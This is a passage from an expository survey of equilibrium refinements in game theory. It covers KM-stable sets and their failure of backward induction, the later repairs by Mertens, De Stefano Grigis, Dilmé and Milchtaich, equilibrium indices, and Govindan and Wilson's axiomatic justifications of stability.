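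Consider two equilibria in which player 1 stays out. If she entered, players 2 and 3 would both choose *a* in one equilibrium and both choose *b* in the other. Entering would give her at most 1 in either case. Let α be the share of her mistaken entries in which she then chooses *a*. By the formula above, choosing *a* together is stable for players 2 and 3 if 1 + 3α − 2 > 0, or α > 1/3. Choosing *b* together is stable if 3α − 2 < 0, or α < 2/3. At least one of these conditions always holds, so every tremble has a nearby equilibrium in which player 1 stays out. Neither equilibrium alone has this property, so the two together form a KM-stable set, with the outcome (2, 0, 0).

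The sequential equilibrium is a KM-stable set by itself, because small minimum probabilities do not stop anyone from randomizing evenly after entry. KM-stability therefore allows both outcomes, while backward induction allows only the one in which player 1 enters. Dilmé mentions that a game in van Damme's 1991 book has the same problem.

Allowing larger sets doesn't exclude the pair. Its two members also belong to different components, unlike in the matching game. To move continuously from both choosing *a* to both choosing *b*, players 2 and 3 have to pass through a point where their probabilities of choosing *a* add up to 1. At any such point, player 1 would get at least 2.75 from entering, so she would not stay out.

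The argument for staying out is weak. If players 2 and 3 expected each other to choose *a*, player 1 could enter and choose *b*, which would give them nothing. They should anticipate this and switch to *b*, but then she would choose *a*. Their plan is a sensible response to her mistakes but not to what she would do if she entered deliberately.

### Trembles that do not match the play they provoke

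De Stefano Grigis attributes the problem in Gul's game to trembles, which dictate what player 1 does when she enters by mistake. If she then chooses *a* and *b* equally often, as in the sequential equilibrium, players 2 and 3 can still settle on *a* because α is above 1/3. Once she has entered, player 1 would rather choose *b*, but she can't shift her mistakes towards it. To choose *b* more often, she would have to enter on purpose, which is worth less to her than staying out.

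Backward induction requires a tremble that is consistent with the play that results from it, so that a player's choice after a first mistake is the best one available to her at that point. Having an equilibrium near every tremble does not guarantee this.

The matching game shows how this can fail. Let *r* be the share of player 1's mistakes that go to B rather than M. Then *q* is 1/4 if *r* is below 1/2 and 3/4 if *r* is above 1/2. At *r* = 1/2, *q* can be anything in between. Plotted against *r*, these equilibria form one unbroken line with a vertical step at *r* = 1/2.

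Suppose a rule assigns a new share of mistakes, *f*, to each point on the line, and *f* varies continuously along it. At the left end, where *r* = 0, *f* is at least *r*, and at the right end, where *r* = 1, *f* is at most *r*. So *f* must equal *r* somewhere on the line, and at that point the mistakes are the ones the rule prescribes.

Backward induction supplies such a rule. If player 1 passes over T by mistake, she should still choose the better of M and B. That is B when *q* is below 1/2, so *f* should be close to 1 there, and M when *q* is above 1/2, where *f* should be close to 0. Around *q* = 1/2, *f* falls quickly from one value to the other. The points at *q* = 1/4 have *r* of at most 1/2 and those at *q* = 3/4 have *r* of at least 1/2, so neither group agrees with the rule. The point that agrees is on the vertical step, at *q* = 1/2. If the tree also offers the lottery Y, player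 1 switches away from B at a different value of *q*. The point of agreement moves to that value, so the sequential equilibrium changes with the lottery.

The KM-stable set contains the two horizontal parts of the line but not the step between them. Because the two parts are disconnected, a continuous rule can assign a tremble that favours B to every point at *q* = 1/4 and a tremble that favours M to every point at *q* = 3/4, so that no point matches its own tremble.

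Gul's game has the same gap. If players 2 and 3 both choose *a*, player 1's best choice after entering is *b*, so α should be 0. But *a* is stable for them only if α is above 1/3. If they both choose *b*, α should be 1, but *b* is stable only if α is below 2/3.

In their 2025 paper, Govindan and Wilson express this as a difference between two requirements. Both concern pairs made up of a small tremble and an equilibrium of the perturbed game near the proposed solution. KM-stability requires every small tremble to appear in some pair. The stronger requirement, which they call a fixed-point property, is that every continuous rule assigning a small tremble to each pair must assign at least one pair its own tremble. If each tremble had exactly one equilibrium, and that equilibrium varied continuously, this would be Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Mertens proved that a set with the property contains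 a proper equilibrium, and therefore a sequential equilibrium of every tree with that normal form. Govindan and Wilson add that any KM-stable set containing no sequential equilibrium lacks the fixed-point property.

Requiring the set to be connected would have been enough in the matching game, because only one number, *r*, matters there. When several kinds of mistake matter independently, connectedness does not guarantee a match. For example, a long ribbon can wind around until it covers a whole disc, yet a continuous rule can assign each point of the ribbon a point of the disc other than the one beneath it. Mertens's later definition therefore imposes a stronger condition of the same kind.

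De Stefano Grigis restores the match in Gul's game another way, by giving player 1 a fourth strategy that imitates a player who reacts. It always gives her slightly less than staying out, so she would never choose it. Against this strategy, player 2 gets 3 if he and player 3 make the same choice and 1 otherwise, while player 3 gets 0 if they make the same choice and 1 otherwise. These payoffs are as if player 2 expected player 1 to copy player 3, while player 3 expected her to do the opposite of player 2. If most of her mistakes go to this strategy, player 2 wants to match and player 3 wants to differ, so both randomize evenly. Her expected payoff from entering is then 2.75, and the only equilibrium of the perturbed game is close to the sequential one, so the pair of equilibria in which she stays out does not survive this tremble.

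Whether this counts against the pair in the original game depends on whether the new strategy is irrelevant. Player 1 will never use it, but it changes what players 2 and 3 want to do if she slips, and Kohlberg and Mertens did not require solutions to withstand such additions.

One-round signaling games do not have this problem. Because a KM-stable set is minimal, each of its members is a limit of equilibria of perturbed games. The receiver's answer to every signal is therefore optimal for some belief, and sequential equilibrium requires nothing more of him in such a game. The sender has no further choice after an unexpected signal. In the matching game and in Gul's game, player 1 must choose again as soon as she leaves the expected path, and the tremble determines that choice.

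## Repairs and what each gives up

One way to repair KM-stable sets is to require a solution to survive more perturbations, including some that let a player choose what to do after his own first mistake. But if too many are allowed, some make foolish plans attractive. Mertens instead kept the original trembles and required a stronger kind of robustness, while Dilmé gave up invariance.

### Perturbing payoffs and whole strategy sets

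Kohlberg and Mertens's 1986 paper already defined two solutions that use larger collections of perturbations. Like KM-stable sets, both are minimal closed sets of equilibria. A hyperstable set survives every small change in the payoffs, both in the game's own table and in every equivalent table. A fully stable set survives every restriction of the players' mixed strategies to polyhedra that lie strictly inside the full strategy sets and almost fill them.

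Such a polyhedron can have several corners close to the same pure strategy, each with a different pattern of mistakes, so the player can choose which mistakes are more likely. That choice restores backward induction. Suppose each player picks a ranking of his strategies and plays each one ε times as often as the one ranked just above it. A player who ranked a worse strategy above a better one would gain by swapping them. In equilibrium, worse mistakes are therefore rarer by at least a factor of ε, and as ε shrinks, play approaches a proper equilibrium. The strategies these rankings produce, together with their mixtures, form a polyhedron of the permitted kind, so every fully stable set contains a proper equilibrium. Hyperstable sets contain one too, because restricting the strategies has the same effect as slightly changing the payoffs of an equivalent game.

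Both solutions can violate admissibility. To see how, raise the rival's payoff from staying out in the chain-store game from 1 to 4:

| | Fight | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Enter | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

The rival always stays out. Yielding weakly dominates fighting, so "Stay out, Yield" is the only admissible equilibrium and the backward induction equilibrium. If the owner's payoff from "Stay out, Fight" is raised to 3.001, that becomes the only equilibrium, so a hyperstable set has to contain it. In an equivalent game that lists a lottery between Fight and Yield as a strategy, a similar bonus can favor the lottery. The hyperstable set therefore contains every mixture of Fight and Yield. The bonus is strange because the game tree ends when the rival stays out, so the owner's payoff cannot depend on what she would have done if he had entered.

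Restrictions on strategies can have a similar effect. Suppose the owner has a third plan, closing the shop, which pays her 0 whatever the rival does. She closes it by mistake 2% of the time when she means to yield and 1% of the time when she means to fight, and the rival enters by mistake 0.1% of the time. If she means to yield, she loses about 0.06 from mistaken closures. If she means to fight, she loses about 0.03 from them, plus 0.001 from fighting the rare entrant. She therefore chooses to fight, and still does if all three error rates shrink in proportion. Every fully stable set of this game contains "Stay out, Fight".

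The failure does no harm here, because the rival stays out anyway. Hyperstable and fully stable sets both satisfy iterated dominance. Subtracting a tiny amount from a weakly dominated strategy's payoffs makes it strictly dominated, so it can be deleted, and hyperstable sets survive such small payoff changes. A similar argument works for fully stable sets.

### Choosing among mistakes

The owner fights because her error rate depends on what she means to do. De Stefano Grigis removes this dependence by giving each player a finite list of error patterns that is the same for every strategy he might intend. If the owner can fight with a given error pattern, she can also yield with it, and yielding is then better. De Stefano Grigis calls the resulting solutions F-stable sets. Hillas and Kohlberg report that Kohlberg and Mertens already knew of this modification, that Philip Reny suggested it in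 unpublished work, and that Hillas discovered it independently in 1990.

In the matching game, letting player 1 choose her pattern of mistakes restores backward induction. She takes T for a sure 1, and player 2 would answer L with probability *q*. Suppose one pattern leads to M 1% of the time and the other leads to B 1% of the time. A slip to M lowers her payoff by 3 − 4*q*, and a slip to B lowers it by 4*q* − 1. If *q* were above 1/2, she would choose the first pattern, player 2 would expect M and answer R, and *q* would fall. If *q* were below 1/2, the reverse would happen. The equilibrium is therefore at *q* = 1/2, as backward induction requires.

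If the first pattern leads to M only half as often, she is indifferent when (3 − 4*q*)/2 = 4*q* − 1, which gives *q* = 5/12. Backward induction requires the same value when the tree also offers a lottery that gives T half the time and M otherwise. Other error rates produce the other values from 1/4 to 3/4, so the F-stable set contains every *q* in that range.

F-stable sets also satisfy invariance, admissibility and iterated dominance, but they depend on how the analyst counts the players. Mertens had proposed a further requirement, player splitting. If two of a player's information sets can never both be reached in the same play, it should not matter whether one agent or two control them. A sender's types are the obvious case, because only one type occurs in each play.

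A signaling game from Hillas's 1990 paper violates this requirement. The sender has four types, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and sends L or R. In the equilibria of interest, all four types send L because the receiver's planned answer to R deters them from sending it. If the types are separate players, each has only two strategies and so only one possible mistake. Letting players choose among mistakes then adds nothing, so the F-stable sets are the same as the KM-stable sets. There are four such sets, each made up of two equilibria, one of which is at an end of a certain line of planned answers.

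Suppose instead that the sender is one person with a plan for all four types. For every answer on that line, she prefers the plan in which only *a* sends R to the plan in which only *d* does, because she loses less from a mistake by *a*. If she can choose her error pattern, she therefore favors mistakes by *a*. She would never willingly send R as *c* or *d*, so a receiver who sees R should put all his weight on *a* and *b*. He then no longer wants to give the planned answer, and the equilibrium fails. Separate agents cannot make this comparison, since no agent cares about the loss from another agent's mistake.

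De Stefano Grigis's remedy adds one or more copies of each strategy that affect the other players exactly as the original does but give their owner a lower payoff. Nobody would choose these copies, but all mistakes lead to them. By setting the copies' payoffs, the analyst can make the agents rank their mistakes as the single sender would. The analyst may also add players whose choices affect nobody else. A set is G-stable if it is minimal among those that survive every perturbation of every such enlarged game.

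G-stable sets always contain a proper equilibrium, and De Stefano Grigis proves that they satisfy invariance, admissibility, iterated dominance and player splitting. The connectedness result is weaker than the original requirement: every game has some G-stable set inside a single component, but other G-stable sets might be spread over several. De Stefano Grigis leaves open whether G-stable sets or Mertens's are the better solution.

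In 1990 Hillas proposed a second definition, which perturbs the players' best replies instead of their strategies. He argued that it met Kohlberg and Mertens's original requirements, but later authors found a problem with invariance and an error in his proof about forward induction. Hillas and Kohlberg regard this definition and later related ones as rough approximations to Mertens's.

### Mertens's stable sets

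In a series of papers from 1987 to 1992, Mertens kept the trembles used to define KM-stability but changed the condition a set of equilibria must meet. KM-stability requires every small tremble to have an equilibrium near the set. Mertens also considers the map that takes each pair of a tremble and a nearby equilibrium to its tremble. This map must still cover all small trembles after any continuous deformation that leaves it unchanged on the boundary.

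In the matching game, the pairs form a curve with two flat pieces joined by a vertical step, plotted above the line of possible values of *r*, the share of player 1's mistakes that go to B. A set fails the test if its shadow on this line can be slid to the two ends without moving the points already there. The KM-stable set, which consists of the two flat pieces, fails because the shadow of the left piece can slide to 0 and the shadow of the right piece to 1. With the step included, the curve is connected from end to end, so the slide would tear it. The Mertens-stable set therefore includes the step, and with it every *q* from 1/4 to 3/4.

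When several kinds of mistake matter, the line becomes a disc or a higher-dimensional solid, and its edge replaces the two ends. The test implies the fixed-point property. Suppose some continuous rule assigned every pair a tremble other than its own. For each pair, draw an arrow from the assigned tremble through the actual one to the edge. Moving every shadow along its arrow would slide the whole covering to the edge and leave the points on the edge in place, which the test rules out. So every continuous rule must assign some pair its own tremble. Now choose a rule that makes each strategy's mistake much rarer than the mistakes that do better against the pair's equilibrium. In a pair that this rule assigns its own tremble, worse mistakes are much rarer, and in the limit this gives a proper equilibrium.

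Sliding alone does not guarantee invariance, because adding a duplicate strategy can change whether a slide is possible. Mertens therefore uses a coarser test. For almost every small tremble, the analyst counts the equilibria in the chosen part of the graph, adding or subtracting 1 for each according to its orientation. The total is the same for all these trembles, and it must not be zero. Govindan and Wilson count with ordinary numbers because counting modulo 2 would reject a set whose total is 2, and they see no intuitive reason to reject it. Mertens also drops minimality and requires the part of the graph above the interior of the trembles to be connected. Hillas and Kohlberg informally interpret the connectedness requirement as requiring the equilibrium to vary continuously with the players' beliefs.

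Mertens-stable sets meet all six of Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements and also satisfy player splitting, but few people can use them. Checking the definition requires constructing the graph of equilibria over all perturbed games and then establishing its topological properties, which Govindan and Wilson call "a forbidding task". Dilmé describes the definition as "remarkably involved and difficult to use in practice".

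As a shortcut, Govindan and Wilson suggest first applying consequences of stability such as invariance and iterated dominance, then looking only at connected sets of admissible equilibria, and finally trying to eliminate the remaining sets with trembles suited to the application. De Sinopoli and colleagues used a combination of these steps to analyze voting. *Stable Outcomes of Generic Games in Extensive Form* adds that, in generic games, the sliding test and the counting test select the same outcomes, and a computation is usually enough to identify them.

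### Counting equilibria: the index

The same kind of count, applied to payoff perturbations, gives the index of a component. A slight change in payoffs usually breaks a component into a few isolated equilibria, each with a sign of +1 or −1. The index is the sum of these signs, which is the same for every slight change. A strict equilibrium, in which every player would lose by deviating, has index +1, and the indices of all components of a game add up to +1. A component with a nonzero index, called essential, cannot vanish under a small change in payoffs, because if no equilibria remained near it, the signs would sum to 0.

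Consider a game in which player 1 can take an outside option. With her payoff first:

| | *l* | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| L | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| R | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

One component is the strict equilibrium (L, *l*). In the other, player 1 takes Out and player 2 would play *l* with probability at most 2/3. The first has index +1, so the second must have index 0. Two small payoff changes confirm this. If player 2 gets a small bonus for choosing *l* when player 1 takes Out, he chooses *l*, since player 1 would never play R. She then switches to L, so no equilibrium remains near the second component. If he instead gets a small bonus *e* for choosing *r* when she takes Out, two equilibria appear near that component. In one, player 1 takes Out and player 2 plays *r*. Both are strict best replies, so its index is +1. In the other, which has index −1, player 2 plays *l* with probability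 2/3 and player 1 plays L with probability *e*/(1 + *e*), which makes him indifferent.

A component with a nonzero index survives every small payoff change in every equivalent game. The converse, that every component with index zero vanishes after some small payoff change in some equivalent game, is harder to prove. Govindan and Wilson had proved a version in which a single bound on the size of the payoff changes must work for all equivalent games. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) conjectured that, in generic game trees, the components with a nonzero index are the only connected hyperstable sets. Pahl and Pimienta proved that a component of a generic two-player game tree is hyperstable exactly when its index is nonzero, and later extended the proof to any number of players. Here a hyperstable component must survive all the payoff changes but need not be minimal. Govindan and Wilson conjecture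 that the equivalence fails for some finite games.

The result replaces a test over infinitely many equivalent games with one number. It also ensures backward induction, because *On Sustainable Equilibria* notes that a component with a nonzero index always contains a Mertens-stable set and therefore a proper equilibrium. Every game has such a component, since the indices add up to +1. But essential components give up admissibility. In the chain-store game where the rival gets 4 from staying out, the only component must have index +1, and it includes the owner's empty threat to fight.

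Essential components and Mertens-stable sets can also disagree about outcomes. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss a 1989 game by van Damme in which player 1 takes T or goes on to choose U or D, while player 2 chooses L, C or R:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| U | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

(U, L) is a strict equilibrium with index +1, so the only other component has index 0. In that component, player 1 takes T and player 2 would choose C with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Giving player 2 a tiny bonus for L and for R when player 1 takes T removes this component. He will then choose C only if player 1 plays both U and D with positive probability, since L is the better reply to U alone and R to D alone. But she is willing to play U only if he chooses C with probability 1/3, and D only if he does so with probability 2/3, so no equilibrium near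 T remains.

The component nevertheless contains two Mertens-stable sets, one in which player 2 mixes L and C and one in which he mixes C and R. Ritzberger, who computed the index in 1994, thought that Mertens's definition eliminated this outcome, but Hillas and Kohlberg show that it does not. They suggest that, if each set could be given its own index, the values might be +1 and −1. They see something unwarranted in rejecting an outcome because two sound patterns of behavior cancel each other. The payoff change that removes the outcome also supports their view, because it rewards player 2 for a plan that he never carries out, whereas trembles affect his choice only through the possibility that player 1 actually plays U or D.

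Govindan and Wilson prefer Mertens's stability for a related reason. In a game enlarged with extra strategies, arbitrary payoff changes make it impossible to match the players' beliefs with beliefs in the original game. Essential components do have the advantage of always containing a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of the game tree. A Mertens-stable set may not, because in some games, such as Mertens's voting example, every such equilibrium is inadmissible.

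### Outcomes in place of sets

Dilmé's 2024 paper defines robustness for outcomes instead of sets. A tremble gives each action a small minimum probability at each information set. An outcome is sequentially stable if, for every sequence of trembles that shrinks to zero, there are strategies whose outcomes converge to it and that are almost optimal at every information set. Almost optimal means that any action played more often than the tremble requires has a payoff within a small amount of the best action's, and this amount also shrinks to zero.

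If "every sequence" is changed to "some sequence" in the definition of sequential stability, the definition describes exactly the outcomes of sequential equilibria. Every sequentially stable outcome is therefore a sequential equilibrium outcome. Gul's game has only one sequential equilibrium outcome, in which player 1 enters, so only that outcome can be sequentially stable.

Every finite game has a sequentially stable outcome, but some would not if the definition required exact optimality. In a game from van Damme's book, player 1 chooses between two branches, and on each of them player 2 gives her 1 unless he slips. With exact optimality, she must take the branch on which he slips less often. Which branch that is depends on the trembles, so no outcome survives them all. If play only has to be almost optimal, the tiny difference between the branches does not matter. Dilmé proves existence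 by changing the payoffs slightly to make them generic, finding a robust outcome for those payoffs, and taking the limit as the changes vanish.

Existence also makes the concept easy to use, since the analyst can work by elimination. In the entry-signaling game, the outcome in which everyone sends the weak signal fails against a single tremble, one in which Strong sends the wrong signal far more often than Weak does. The strong-signal outcome is the only other sequential one, so it must be sequentially stable, and the analyst need not check it against every tremble. Analysts can also delete an action that is not optimal in any sequential equilibrium with the proposed outcome, or replace a subgame that has only one sequential outcome with that outcome. In signaling games, sequentially stable outcomes pass the intuitive criterion, and for generic payoffs they coincide with the outcomes of KM-stable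 sets.

This repair gives up invariance. In the game with the outside option, the outcome Out is not sequentially stable if player 1 makes a single choice among Out, L and R. R gives her at most 1, so she plays it only by mistake. Under a tremble in which she plays L by mistake ten times as often as R, player 2 gets 10/11 from *l* and 3/11 from *r*. He therefore plays *l*, and she prefers L to Out.

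Now let player 1 first choose between Out and In, and choose between L and R only after In. Out is sequentially stable in this tree. After In, player 1 plays R and player 2 plays *r*. Each strictly prefers this choice if the other is likely enough to make the matching one, so small mistakes do not change it. In then gives player 1 a payoff of about 1, so she chooses Out. The tremble cannot make player 2 expect L, because it only leads player 1 to choose In, and she then chooses between L and R separately.

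The two trees of Kohlberg and Mertens's three-choice game have the same table, so invariance requires the same answer for both. Dilmé's concept gives the same answer when *x* is between 1 and 2, since T is not sequentially stable in either tree. When *x* is between 0 and 1, T becomes sequentially stable if player 1 chooses in two steps, although no KM-stable set has that outcome.

Admissibility can fail too, most clearly when players move at the same time, because every Nash outcome of a simultaneous game is sequentially stable. If the rival and the owner in the original chain-store game choose their plans simultaneously, "Stay out, Fight" is sequentially stable, because entry happens only by mistake and planning to fight it barely lowers the owner's expected payoff. If she moves after seeing him enter, she has to choose a good reply to entry, so the outcome is no longer sequentially stable.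 Dilmé regards almost optimal play and trembles at each information set as necessary for a concept that selects a single outcome, exists in all games and still has selection power. These choices suit applications in which the game tree describes who knows what and when, but they are less useful to an analyst who is unsure how to draw the tree.

### Optimal for every belief

Milchtaich requires robustness to beliefs rather than to trembles. A strategy combination is an agnostic sequential equilibrium if it is a sequential equilibrium with every consistent system of beliefs, not just one. For each information set, the definition considers the smallest sets of departures from the equilibrium that could explain how play got there, and requires the player's action to be optimal under each explanation. Because the definition does not need trembles, it also applies to games with a continuum of actions.

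This requirement is so strong that many games have no solution. In the chain-store game where the rival can enter cheaply or in force, suppose staying out gives him a payoff of 4, so he never enters. The owner wants to fight a cheap entry and yield to an entry in force. Both explanations of an entry are consistent, but neither reply is optimal under both, so no agnostic sequential equilibrium exists. Milchtaich addresses this with a set-valued version, which leaves the owner's reply unspecified but still predicts that the rival stays out.

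Restricting beliefs can also restore equilibria. In the entry-signaling game, fighting after an unexpected weak signal is not optimal for every belief, so the strong-signal equilibria are not agnostic. But if the Entrant considers only types who could have gained from the signal, he must believe that he faces Weak, and fighting becomes optimal. Ruling out beliefs shrinks the set of equilibria under ordinary refinements of sequential equilibrium but enlarges it under Milchtaich's, because an action then has to be optimal for fewer beliefs. Milchtaich shows that the two approaches can select the same equilibria in the Beer-Quiche version.

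Agnostic sequential equilibrium depends on the tree in the same way as Dilmé's concept. In the game with the outside option, Out fails if player 1 makes a single choice, because player 2 might believe that she played L. It passes if she chooses in two steps, because the simplest explanation for In is that she deviated once and will still play R as planned.

In the table, "Partly" means that every game has at least one solution inside a single component. Sequentially stable outcomes and agnostic sequential equilibria are single objects, so connectedness does not apply to them.

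| Solution | Backward induction | Invariance | Admissibility | Iterated dominance | Connectedness | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KM-stable set | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Hard to verify |
| Hyperstable set | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Must survive payoff changes that no tree could produce |
| Fully stable set | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | A player's own mistakes can make a bad plan attractive |
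| F-stable set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Changes if a player is split into agents |
| G-stable set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Must be tested in many enlarged games |
| Mertens-stable set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very hard to verify |
| Essential component | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Can reject Mertens-stable outcomes |
| Sequentially stable outcome | Yes | No | No | Only for strict dominance | Does not apply | Accepts every Nash outcome of a simultaneous game |
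| Agnostic sequential equilibrium | Yes | No | No | Only for strict dominance | Does not apply | May not exist |

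## How an added player who mimics another removes an equilibrium

Mertens-stable sets meet every requirement on Kohlberg and Mertens's list, but their definition is topological and does not explain why a rational player should care how a graph of equilibria covers a set of trembles. Since 2004 Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson have tried to derive stability from axioms about rational play. Their theorems share the idea that a solution must contain a stable set if it contains a backward induction equilibrium of a game and still does so whenever the analyst enlarges the game in ways that should not matter.

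### Turning a tremble into an option

The 2006 theorem assumes Invariance and Strong Backward Induction. Invariance requires that if a solution selects a set in one game, it selects an equivalent set in every game with the same reduced normal form. Strong Backward Induction requires that, for every way of letting the probabilities of mistakes go to zero, the selected set contains a corresponding quasi-perfect equilibrium.

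The exact condition assigns each information set *h* two small positive probability bounds, one lower and one upper. Every action at *h* must have at least the lower probability, and only actions that are optimal against the other players' perturbed play may exceed the upper one. For every sequence of such bounds that shrinks to zero, the selected set must contain a limit of strategy profiles that obey them. Govindan and Wilson proved that a solution satisfying both assumptions selects only sets that survive every small tremble, as KM-stable sets do, though the selected sets need not be minimal.

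The proof for two players starts with an arbitrary tremble, in which each player's mistakes follow some mixed strategy τ. It redraws the tree so that each player first decides whether to commit to the lottery τ, and chooses among her ordinary strategies only if she declines. The lottery is redundant, so by Invariance the solution stays the same. The proof then sets bounds so that she takes the lottery at least 1% of the time but makes any mistake among her ordinary strategies at most 0.01% of the time, so nearly all her mistakes follow τ. As these percentages shrink, a quasi-perfect equilibrium of the new tree turns into an equilibrium that survives the original tremble. Since τ was arbitrary, the selected set survives every tremble.

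Cho and Kreps wrote in 1987 that an intuitive story for the full strength of stability was "beyond our powers". Govindan and Wilson reply that invariance supplies much of that story. They prove that if an equilibrium component of a generic signaling game is not stable, the analyst can add one redundant strategy for the sender, a lottery over the sender's existing strategies, that leaves the component without a proper equilibrium.

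In the entry-signaling game, suppose that one sender plans for both types, that both types send the weak signal, and that the Entrant would certainly fight after a strong one. This equilibrium is proper because a mistake by Weak alone lowers the sender's average payoff by 0.3, while a mistake by Strong alone lowers it by 0.9. Now suppose the sender can also choose a lottery that leaves the plan unchanged 90% of the time, switches only Weak to the strong signal 5% of the time, and switches only Strong 5% of the time. The lottery lowers the average payoff by only 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.06, so it is by far the most common mistake. When it produces a strong signal, Strong sent it with probability 0.9, so the Entrant retreats and the equilibrium fails.

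Changing the Entrant's plan does not save the equilibrium. If he fights after a strong signal with probability *x*, where *x* is at least 1/2, the loss from the lottery is 0.1(*x* − 0.4) and the loss from a slip by Weak alone is 0.1 + 0.2*x*, which is always larger. Slips by Weak alone are therefore negligible, and the Entrant always assigns probability at least 0.9 to facing Strong.

Invariance has a surprising effect even when players see every move. In an example from the 2006 paper, two players, Row and Column, take turns, and each can stop the game or let it continue. The payoffs from stopping are (1, 0) at the first move, (0, 2) at the second, (3, 0) at the third and (0, 4) at the fourth. If neither player stops, both get 0. By backward induction, each player stops at the first opportunity.

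Now suppose that Row, after declining to stop at the first move, can commit to a lottery. With probability 1 − δ it stops the game there after all. Otherwise it continues, and at the third move it stops a quarter of the time. Column sees only that the game has continued. If he were certain to stop at the second move, Row would prefer the lottery to continuing deliberately, because the lottery might still give her 1. Column would then do better by continuing, since that would give him 4 three quarters of the time, or 3 on average, against 2 from stopping. So he has to randomize. He is willing to do so when two thirds of the Rows who continue come from the lottery, because half of all Rows would then stop at the third move. Row is indifferent between the lottery and continuing deliberately when Column stops with probability

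α = (8 + δ)/(12 − 3δ).

The value of α rises from 2/3 to 1 as δ goes from 0 to 1. A closed solution that satisfies Invariance must therefore include every α from 2/3 to 1, although backward induction in the original tree allows only α = 1.

The theorem holds under a weaker invariance condition than this. In *Axiomatic Justification of Stable Equilibria*, a draft of the same work, Govindan and Wilson (2004) required only that the selected set contain the equivalents of some set that the solution selects in the larger game. Strong Backward Induction is harder to defend as a starting point, because it requires a match to every pattern of vanishing mistakes, which is already much of what stability means. The later theorems require only one quasi-perfect equilibrium and obtain the rest by allowing more kinds of enlargement.

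### A bystander who disables backward induction

One reason for adding players as well as strategies concerns the formal concept behind backward induction. Kohlberg and Mertens argued in an appendix to their 1986 paper that requiring a sequential equilibrium cannot be enough to imply stability. A dummy player, who has payoffs but no moves, makes the difficulty visible. Here is the chain-store game with a bystander added as an illustration, whose payoff comes third:

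| | Fight | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 1, 3, 0 | 1, 3, 1 |
| Enter | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0 |

Without the bystander, the owner can move after seeing the rival enter, and she then has to yield. With the bystander, every tree with this table makes her choose without knowing whether the rival has entered. The bystander's payoff depends on her choice even when the rival stays out, so she has to choose in that case too. If she could see the rival's move, she could plan to fight if he enters and yield if he stays out, and the table contains no such plan. If she expects him to stay out, fighting and yielding both give her 3, so "Stay out, Fight" is a sequential equilibrium in every such tree, even though the smallest chance of entry would make her yield.

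One way to restore the right answer is to use quasi-perfect equilibrium, which requires the owner to reply optimally to a small chance of entry. Another is to require that the solution not depend on a bystander who affects nobody. The bystander can then be removed, which leaves the ordinary tree, where sequential equilibrium is enough.

Govindan and Wilson (2012) impose three axioms in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection for Generic Two‐Player Games*. Every equilibrium in a solution must use undominated strategies, and at least one must be quasi-perfect. The solutions must also stay the same when the analyst embeds the game in a larger one with more strategies and players, provided the original players keep the same feasible strategies and expected payoffs whatever the newcomers do. For two-player game trees with generic payoffs, the axioms imply that each solution is an essential component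 of the equilibria in undominated strategies, and therefore a Mertens-stable set.

The redundant-lottery argument fails with three players. It worked in the entry-signaling game because a single sender planned for both types, so one lottery could link Weak's mistakes to Strong's. If Weak and Strong are separate players, no lottery over Weak's signals affects how often Strong makes mistakes. Govindan and Wilson conclude that backward induction and the 2012 form of invariance cannot rule out the weak-signal component in the three-player version. Their 2025 theorem therefore allows enlargements that are not strictly redundant.

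### The three axioms of 2025

Axiom B, the backward induction axiom, applies to any table that is the normal form of a game tree with perfect recall. It requires every solution of the table to contain a strategy combination equivalent to a quasi-perfect equilibrium of that tree. The same table can come from several trees, so a solution must meet this requirement for each of them.

Axiom D* says that a solution should not change when the analyst adds a dominated strategy that gives nobody a new reason to prefer one of the original strategies to another. Formally, games *G* and *G*′ have the same solutions if *G*′ results from *G* by adding strategies that meet three conditions:

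- Each new strategy is weakly dominated, and payoffs among the old strategies stay the same.
- The two games have the same Nash equilibria.
- There is a map *f*, linear in each player's strategy, that translates strategy combinations of *G*′ into combinations of *G* and leaves the original ones alone. For any σ′ close to the original combinations, player *n* weakly prefers one original strategy to another against σ′ in *G*′ exactly when she does so against *f*(σ′) in *G*.

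Under the third condition, every mistake in the larger game corresponds to one in the smaller game, so the analyst can compare beliefs across the two games.

A weaker condition, such as requiring only that an added strategy leave the equilibrium payoffs unchanged, would allow additions that change which equilibrium is selected. Govindan and Wilson describe a game in which two players in turn can take an outside option, and if neither does, they play a two-by-two game. The whole game's equilibrium payoffs are (3, 6) and (4, 3), and repeatedly deleting dominated strategies leaves only (3, 6). Giving player 1 one more move in the last stage does not change the two equilibrium outcomes, but repeated deletion now leaves (4, 3).

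Axiom I* makes the same demand for added players. Govindan and Wilson call the original players insiders and the new ones outsiders. The solutions of *G* must be the translations, under a map *f*, of the solutions of any larger game that meets these conditions:

- Whatever the insiders do, every equilibrium among the outsiders uses only a certain subset of the outsiders' strategies.
- As long as the outsiders keep to that subset, each insider can still bring about every mixed strategy he had in *G*.
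- When the outsiders are close to that subset, each insider ranks his strategies as he would rank their translations in *G*.

Outsiders may therefore interfere with the original game, but only through choices they never make in equilibrium. This gives the insiders new ways to make mistakes.

The 2025 theorem shows that Mertens-stable sets satisfy Axioms B, D* and I*. It also shows that if another solution concept satisfies these axioms, each solution it selects in a generic game tree contains a Mertens-stable set, whatever the number of players. All members of a solution in such a game have the same outcome, so every outcome that the axioms allow is the outcome of a Mertens-stable set.

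### A strategy Weak would never use

The entry-signaling game with Weak, Strong and the Entrant as three players illustrates the axioms. In the weak-signal component, the Entrant would fight after a strong signal with probability *x* ≥ 1/2, so Weak would get −1 − 2*x* from sending a strong signal.

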